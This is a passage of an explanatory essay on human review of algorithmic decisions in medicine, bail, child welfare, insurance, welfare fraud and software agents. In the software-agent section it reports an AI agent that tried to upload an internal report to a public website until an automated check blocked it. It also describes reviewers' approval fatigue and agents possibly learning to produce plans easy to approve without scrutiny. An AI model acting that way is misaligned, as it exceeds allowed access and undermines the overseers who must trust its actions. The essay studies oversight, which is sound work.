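The lights show a doctor where to look, which general training cannot do. But the errors in the trial may have been easier for other language models to detect than those in a clinic, because the researchers added them on purpose. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one and show a green light. A doctor who has learned to rely on the colours might then check less carefully than before. The trial also gave doctors the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

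### Forming a view first

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice, so that it doesn't anchor them. Researchers call this and similar measures "cognitive forcing". In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several versions in an online experiment about choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide for themselves first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. With these measures, people followed the AI's wrong advice less often than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. Participants liked the most effective versions least, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others.

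Schlicker and colleagues expected participants in their heart-sound experiment to do better if they classified each sound before seeing the AI's advice. Half of the participants did this and could then change their answer. They were no more accurate overall than those who saw the advice from the start. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they were right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group.

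With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the result is too little to conclude that forming a view first does harm. But it shows that anchoring cannot fully explain automation bias, because these participants had already written down an answer, often a correct one, and then changed it. A person who is unsure of their own answer and believes the system is 96% accurate has a reason to defer to it, whichever answer came first.

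The remedy also faces the verification dilemma, because a doctor must do the whole task by hand to reach an independent diagnosis. It may still be worthwhile for rare and serious decisions, or to maintain doctors' skills, which Schlicker and colleagues mention as a possible benefit.

### What planted errors can and cannot show

Ordinary hospital records rarely show why a doctor agreed with a system. In an experiment, researchers can plant errors in the system's advice and decide at random who gets them. If the people who got wrong advice do worse, the advice is the likely cause. These experiments therefore give good evidence that wrong advice can mislead trained professionals.

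Experiments are much less informative about how often reviewers follow wrong advice outside the laboratory, because planted errors are usually far more common than real ones would be in a system that a hospital was willing to buy. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the mammogram readers were responding to a simulated product, so the figures do not carry over directly to practice. The total harm depends on both how often a system is wrong and how often people follow its errors. If a system in a laboratory is wrong in about 30 of 100 cases and people follow 60% of its errors, they make about 18 mistakes. If a system on a ward is wrong in only 2 of 100 cases, people make fewer than two mistakes even if they are less vigilant and follow 80% of its errors.

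People may well be less vigilant with a reliable system, because they have less reason to expect an error. They also face fatigue and interruptions at work that are absent in a laboratory. AHRQ, a US government agency for health care research, notes that time pressure and heavy workloads make over-reliance more likely. A doctor on a ward, however, can talk to the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, which participants in the heart-sound experiment could not do.

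Experiments that last an hour or two also miss what people learn over months. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) report in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* that when a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs, radiologists at first rejected 30% of its positive findings. By the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the software was usually right or stopped checking so carefully, and the rejection rate alone doesn't show which.

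Planting errors also requires an answer key, so the medical experiments test whether people can check for errors, not whether they can check the value judgments behind the key. Participants in the heart-sound experiment were instructed to count murmurs as abnormal, but not irregular, fast or slow heartbeats. That definition suited the recordings, but a clinic that used it for screening would be choosing which heart problems to look for. Participants had no way to object to the definition, and even a doctor who classified every sound correctly would have shown only that they could apply it.

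## Human approval in courts, clinics, insurers and software work

Outside the laboratory, researchers have no set of correct answers to check decisions against. A judge, social worker or insurance doctor who overrides a system's output may be correcting a mistake, making one, or pursuing an aim that the system does not account for. Researchers therefore have to find out what the overrides achieved as well as how often they happened.

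### What a judge must know about a score

The best-known American ruling on risk scores in sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high-risk, and the trial judge mentioned the rating before sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the score because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret.

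The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score, but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required them to give other reasons that support the sentence independently. The report containing the score must also include warnings, among them that:

- the company does not reveal how it weighs the factors;
- the score compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
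- some studies have questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool needs regular monitoring and updating.

These warnings advise judges to be careful without explaining how. A judge who reads that the score may overrate minority defendants does not learn by how much, and can only ignore the warning or guess at a correction. They also do not mention the choice to predict arrests or the cut-off for a "high" score. The requirement to give other reasons is easy to meet, because a judge can almost always cite the defendant's criminal record. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

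### When judges depart from a score

Judges often depart from risk scores. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research and concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia barely changed incarceration rates, although the tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants. Some judges followed the recommendations far more closely than others.

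Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. Under the version introduced in March 2011, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction by using a period when judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges, who can say that the tool advised release if a released defendant commits a crime. Judges had apparently been counting the risk to themselves as part of the harm of a false negative, and the recommendation reduced that risk.

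That protection did not help all defendants equally. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises an earlier study by Albright, which found that the racial gap in incarceration grew after Kentucky's reform. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more, and judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often when the defendant was Black.

In Virginia, judges received risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. According to the abstract of Megan Stevenson's talk *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard, 2021), they gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but the prison population did not fall, even though the judges' instructions said that reducing it was the purpose. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, also found no detectable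 gain in public safety. They attribute this partly to judges systematically departing from the recommendations, which suggests that the judges had "alternative objectives".

One such objective was leniency towards the young. In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report that judges gave young defendants lighter sentences despite their high risk of reoffending. Suppose that a 19-year-old has a 60% risk and a 45-year-old convicted of the same crime has a 30% risk. A judge who gives the 19-year-old the shorter sentence may know the risks and believe that young people are less to blame for what they do. When a tool adds points for youth and a judge is lenient for the same reason, the difference is about punishment, but a researcher who assumed that judges care only about risk would record a bad prediction by the judge.

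### Which overrides beat the algorithm

Mistakes are easier to identify in bail decisions, because the law often limits what judges may consider. In the large mid-Atlantic city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, judges must release most defendants and may detain people only for the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime.

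The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or get arrested. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge's overrides made the selection worse. Being more lenient than the algorithm does not count against a judge, because both groups contain 80 people. The comparison therefore measures how well a judge predicts risk separately from how much risk the judge accepts.

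Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues could estimate this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient judges released the kinds of people whom stricter judges detained.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to override.

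The more skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have found its best judges by counting overrides. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less skilled judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They were more likely to have worked in law enforcement, but the two groups had similar amounts of experience as judges.

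The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a more favourable picture of judges. The court's staff showed the tool's recommendation in some cases and withheld it in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports that the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in just over 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate, but following it automatically would have made them worse.

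These results may conflict less than they seem. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, while the Wisconsin researchers also counted it as an error to demand cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. A tool that ranks people well but recommends cash bail too readily could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which analyzed preliminary data from the trial, suggests that the recommendations were unnecessarily severe unless the county gave great weight to preventing misconduct. It also found some evidence that the tool made decisions more lenient for women regardless of their risk, and stricter for men it rated as risky.

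### Screeners who saw past a faulty score

The strongest field evidence for human review comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County. In August 2016 the county began showing its call workers a score from 1 to 20 for each call, based on predictions of whether a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal reached 18, the screen labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who wanted to close the case needed a supervisor's approval.

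The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding wrong inputs into the score. For example, some database queries had returned zeros for events that were in the records. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In a study of 11,802 calls, De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore compare the scores the workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

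Workers had not been ignoring the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its arrival, but chose more of the high-scoring calls and fewer of the others. They also noticed when something was wrong:

- They investigated 66% of all calls with the "mandatory" label, but 57% of those that had it only because of the fault.
- Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% if the true score was higher and about 30% otherwise.
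- When a call should have had the label, they were about as likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

The visits that followed suggest they were right. For displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services after more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, and after 15% of the others. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the tool varied with race or neighbourhood poverty in a way that widened existing gaps.

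This is better evidence about ordinary work than an experiment with planted errors, because trained staff were making real decisions about children and did not know that anyone would study the fault. Not every investigation after a false label was a mistake, which makes the 57% figure less alarming. A family whose true score was just below the cut-off may still have needed a visit.

The workers were better at spotting danger that the score had missed than at dismissing danger it had overestimated. Except among the highest scores, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. The errors they corrected came from wrong data, and the study does not test whether they could have corrected the choice to predict removals or to set the label at 18.

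### Mammograms: one reader or two

In Sweden's MASAI trial, an AI system's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish screening programme. In the trial's AI group, software scored each woman's images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

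*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. That means roughly 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, which fits the 44% reduction in workload that Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group (*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*).

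The final results appeared in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026). They cover nearly 106,000 women and concentrate on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
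| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% fall in interval cancers reported in headlines could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse, and the researchers had decided beforehand that "much worse" meant a 20% rise. Among the 53,000 women in the AI group, that would be about 19 more interval cancers. The limit is a value judgment about how many late diagnoses are worth accepting to free radiologists for other work.

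The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, though its benefit to patients is less certain. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 people in the AI group, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Many of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

The MASAI trial is strong evidence that people and AI can share a task safely. A radiologist read every mammogram, and the software saved time by reducing the number of second readings, so nobody had to read faster. But the trial compared two complete screening arrangements, so it does not show how often radiologists rejected the software's marks or whether they were right to do so.

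### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the code for a test or treatment and the code for the patient's illness appear together on a list of combinations that Cigna accepts. PxDx depends on human sign-off as many predictive systems do, although it does not predict anything. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it for medical reasons, so a Cigna doctor signs each denial.

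In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

One of the denials was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of successful appeals would be weak evidence that few denials were wrong.

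Cigna made the important value judgment earlier, when it decided what to put on the list. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for without review. In a presentation, the company estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial, and acknowledged "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. A doctor who later signed a batch of those denials would have had no occasion to ask whether the saving was worth it.

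Cigna (2023) disputes this picture, describing PxDx as a simple way to speed up payments for common, inexpensive procedures, using software that matches codes and involves no AI or algorithm. A spokesperson told Healthcare Finance News that the process pays the vast majority of claims automatically and that its denials make up less than 1% of all claims. Cigna also says that the review takes place after treatment and that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial (InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*). If so, PxDx does less harm than the number of denials suggests, but this doesn't show that the doctors' signatures added anything.

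Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but let some of the patients argue that Cigna had breached its duties to its health plan members. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, he rejected the view that a review satisfies the plan as long as a medical director "pushes the button". Judges assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' account is true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna did. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

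The case was still at the evidence stage in August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the proposed order, the patients would have until 29 October 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of a larger group, and the last arguments on that question would be due in March 2027. The existing schedule puts the trial in November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

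### Approving a software agent's steps

Programmers who use AI agents may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day. In manual mode, for example, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command that could change something. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

That figure alone does not show that users are careless, since nearly all of the commands may be harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

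Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this problem "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. The decline within a single session fits that description well. The low starting point needs another explanation and may be due to the setting, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose if something broke. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing manual approval with its own product, so an independent test is desirable.

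The same users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. Users see plans less often than permission requests, and a plan concerns what the user is trying to achieve, which the user knows better than the agent does. Judging a single command requires technical knowledge of what it might damage.

People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience, according to an Anthropic study summarised in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users watching for signs of trouble instead of checking every step. The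 most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that many interruptions were real interventions. But experienced users still let more than 90% of turns pass without interrupting, and the study does not show how many problems they missed.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual users. Auto mode blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own working environment. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to put it on a public website instead, but auto mode stopped it. If the test results hold up, many users will be safer, but they will also be relying on Anthropic's view of which risks deserve an interruption unless they write their own rules.

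### Time, information and authority

Some reviewers are given too many cases to review each one properly. One Cigna medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Working full time on nothing else, about 340 hours, the doctor would have had ten seconds for each claim. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 10,000 hours. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled, and could have seen from those counts that nobody was reviewing the cases individually.

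Allegheny's call workers had time to look into a case. They heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information when the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key reason for the good results. They add that the tool displayed only a score. A neat summary of the inputs might have helped workers notice the fault or persuaded them not to open the records.

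The bail judges could all see and hear things that the algorithm could not, but this extra information made most judges' decisions worse. Judges get little useful feedback, because they never find out how the people they detained would have behaved. Call workers get feedback when they decide to investigate, because a visit then shows whether the family needed help, but the calls they close don't lead to a visit.

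Reviewers also need to be able to disagree without too much effort or risk to themselves. In Allegheny County, workers closed about a third of the calls labelled "mandatory", although each closure required a supervisor's approval. A Cigna doctor was presumably allowed to refuse to sign, but refusing would have meant opening a file, and the process saved money because doctors did not open files. For elected judges, the risk of disagreeing can depend on how close the next election is. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often seems to have protected the judges more than the public.

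### Losing the skill to disagree

The call workers in Allegheny County had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always worked with a score, would catch as many errors.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, yet they must take over when it fails, which is when the task is hardest. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of quality and train agents on them, approvals from tired users will reward agents for producing plans that are easy to accept without scrutiny.

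Medicine offers some direct evidence of lost skill. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. The evidence on people who supervise software agents is weaker, and consists largely of users' own reports and research on other kinds of AI use.

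Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives users documents to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The users who learned to interrupt more often have adapted to some extent, but with fewer approvals they also get less practice at judging individual steps.

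Mitchell and colleagues propose regular work without AI, breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors to check whether reviewers still catch them. An employer could respond to a missed error by giving the reviewer a rest or more training. They warn that the employer could also use the results to monitor and grade its staff, who might then learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones.

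## Reviewing the design choices instead of single cases

Even a rested reviewer who catches every planted error decides one case at a time. Nobody asks that reviewer whether a court should predict arrests, or how many wasted visits are acceptable to reach one more patient. Developers and managers settled those questions before the first case, so an organisation that wants people to approve its value judgments could ask them at that stage.

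### Green's argument

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes a detailed case for moving review to this earlier stage. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful". His argument against relying on them has four steps:

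1. These policies let agencies use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. People mostly cannot provide the protection that the policies expect from them.
3. The policies therefore make flawed systems look safe, and they shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who use it.
4. Agencies should instead have to justify the system itself, show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

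Much of the evidence from courts and laboratories supports the second step. Most of the bail judges made worse selections than the algorithm, and doctors followed wrong advice even after 20 hours of training. But the call workers in Allegheny County corrected many faulty scores, as Green acknowledges. The workers may also have reduced a racial gap. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) cites an analysis by Cheng and colleagues in which the county's algorithm alone produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the calls selected for investigation, and the workers reduced it to 9%.

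The second step is therefore too strong as a general rule. The conclusion follows from the weaker claim that nobody should assume oversight works before testing it with the staff, system and workload in question. A county that bought Allegheny's tool but gave its workers less time, or no access to the original records, could not count on the same result.

For the third step, Green shows how officials and vendors use human oversight to defend their systems. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when the public objected. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. These cases do not show how many agencies would have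 given up their systems without a human reviewer to point to.

Part of the third step would hold even if reviewers made no mistakes. If officers in Detroit had rejected every false match, that would not have settled whether the city should use facial recognition on its residents at all, and their success would have made the programme easier to defend.

The proposal in the fourth step would first ban some uses, however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, an agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If individual circumstances matter a lot and the algorithm is unreliable, people would decide alone. If the decision follows fixed rules and the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm could make most of the decision. In mixed cases, people would decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm helps them. The agency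 would run these experiments first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the system. An elected body, or the public through a consultation, would then review the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in this way.

These experiments would need a definition of success, which depends on the cost ratio. An agency therefore has to state its values before it can test whether people and the system work well together.

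### Writing the choices down

In the fictional hospital, a statement of the main choices could fit on one page:

- **Target:** death on the ward or transfer to intensive care, with a note of the patients this misses.
- **Cost ratio:** a missed patient counts as four times as bad as a wasted visit, so the threshold is 20%. The training data carry no extra weights.
- **Expected results per 1,000 patients:** 60 true alerts, 90 false alarms and 40 missed patients.
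- **Responsibility:** the names of the people who approved these choices, their reasons, and the date of the next review.

Few people have a firm opinion about a ratio of four to one, but a head nurse can say whether the ward has time for 90 wasted visits. The statement also exposes contradictions. If the hospital's doctors say they would make nine wasted visits to reach one more patient, the threshold should be 10%. A hospital may hesitate to publish a number that seems to put a value on a missed patient, but its threshold implies that value anyway, and without the statement nobody outside the project can object to it.

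A decision curve in the model's report lets readers who reject the hospital's ratio see how the model performs under their own, but it doesn't show whether the target was a good choice. A model that predicts cost could have an excellent curve and still miss the sickest patients.

Setting thresholds locally helps when places differ. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for bail decisions, drew on 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that in some places that use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so courts there detain too many people. A patient can choose the threshold for a biopsy, but that would not work for the ward alert, because a patient who asked for a visit at a 2% risk would take the doctor away from someone else.

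Impact assessments require an agency to describe a system's likely effects before using it. Several of the policies Green reviewed include such assessments, usually covering accuracy and fairness. None requires the agency to test how well staff work with the system or to let the public decide whether to adopt it.

### Letting people build the rule

Participatory design gives the people affected by a system a part in making it. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose who received each donation, often based on convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would share food more fairly, but sending food to poorer areas might mean longer drives for volunteers.

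The 23 participants were three staff members, eight representatives of recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together). Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in travel time, poverty, recent donations and other factors. A training algorithm used these choices to build a model of that person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Fifteen of them later picked the version that represented them better, and ten of those chose the trained model over their own rules.

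For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the rankings become votes. With three recipients, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. If one model ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then B wins with 3 points. A staff member sees the 12 recipients with the most points and makes the final choice.

Nearly all participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. Averaging their proposals gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each staff member had about 15 votes out of 100, and each recipient representative had three. This weighting is also a value judgment, but the participants made it openly and anyone can look it up.

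*WeBuildAI* also reports a test of the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received the least would have received about 20% of the donations instead of 5%, and the median trip would have been 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. The charity had not yet used the algorithm for real deliveries, so the test does not show whether volunteers would have accepted those trips.

Through the process, the staff learned that some of them favoured large organisations and others medium-sized ones, and that volunteers cared less about travel time than one staff member had assumed. But the answers also depended on the method. One staff member gave priority to poverty and income when writing rules, and to travel time when comparing pairs. She decided that the model based on her comparisons was closer to what mattered in practice than the one based on her rules. Either model alone would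 have given a misleading picture of her values.

The people who ate the food did not take part because the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. All but one of the participants were white. *The Right to AI* (2025) describes a wider dispute about whether participation gives people real influence or is mostly symbolic. Allegheny County held meetings about its child-welfare tool, but according to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, no official document records that the designers considered the objections of affected families.

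### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to be open about its values in a system with much more at stake. When residents apply for welfare, a caseworker can refer a suspicious application to investigators, who may ask for bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city began designing Smart Check in 2019, a model meant to replace caseworkers in deciding whom to refer, and to refer fewer people, more accurately.

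The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city then had to say what it meant by treating groups fairly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first version's results on several measures:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
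| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and to Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

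In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The council objected to variables such as age, and the developers removed them. In March 2022 the council still advised the city to stop altogether. It argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

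In a trial run that had no consequences for applicants, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers reweighted these groups in the training data until the gap almost disappeared. This widened another gap, between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

In 2023 the city used the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, an employee checked the model's label for each one. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often than non-Dutch applicants and men, reversing the earlier bias. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The city's own project page on openresearch.amsterdam is more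 favourable, reporting that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. According to both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination. In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot, which had cost roughly €500,000.

Openness clearly helped, because the city had said in advance what would count as unfair and so had a reason to stop. But stating a value did not ensure that the model's results would be consistent with it for new applicants. The value judgment implied by a threshold can also change between the training data and real use. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56. About half of the training cases deserved investigation, but far fewer ordinary applications do. If the real share was 10% and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would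 correspond to a risk of only about 12%. Flagging applications above a 56% risk implies that a needless investigation is slightly worse than a missed problem, whereas flagging them above a 12% risk implies that a missed problem is about seven times as bad as a needless investigation. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low.

The city was also more willing to be open than to share the decision. The Participation Council could change the list of variables but could not stop the pilot, and the elected city council heard about Smart Check only in the month it was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, told the journalists that the many protocols had hidden political questions, such as when profiling is justified.

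### Testing the reviewers

Where people do review single cases, an organisation can measure how well they do it by inserting known errors. Airports have long done this with baggage screeners. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the screener finds out straight afterwards that the threat was not real.

Research on visual search helps explain why this is useful. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments with images of luggage suggested that when threats are rare, people become readier to answer "nothing there", but no worse at telling threats from harmless objects. Short bursts of practice with many threats and immediate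 feedback helped them stay alert when threats became rare again, so inserted errors may improve vigilance as well as measure it.

The measurement can overstate how well screeners detect threats, because inserted threats make threats more common and may look different from real ones. Airports also send undercover testers through checkpoints with real objects. In 2015, ABC News reported that such testers had got banned items past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

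An insurer could easily run a similar audit by slipping claims it clearly should pay into each batch of denials. A doctor who signs denials without opening the files would deny those claims too. On a hospital ward, a fake alert could take a doctor away from a real patient, so it would be safer to mix old cases into a training session. The audit also needs enough planted errors to estimate the detection rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%. With 150 of 200, the range narrows to about 68% to 81%.

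### The case against predicting at all

Better paperwork and better reviewers might only make a bad practice look respectable. Wang and colleagues criticise what they call "predictive optimization", which means using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They argue that seven shortcomings keep recurring:

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student who is likely to drop out may be moving to another city, so extra tutoring would not help.
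2. The target differs from what people care about, as arrests differ from crimes.
3. The training data differ from the people whom the system will score. A lender knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict. A formula with two inputs predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
5. Errors fall unequally on different groups, and adjusting the algorithm cannot remove the conflict between fairness criteria.
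6. People need explanations and appeals to contest a decision, and providing these uses up much of the money that automation saves.
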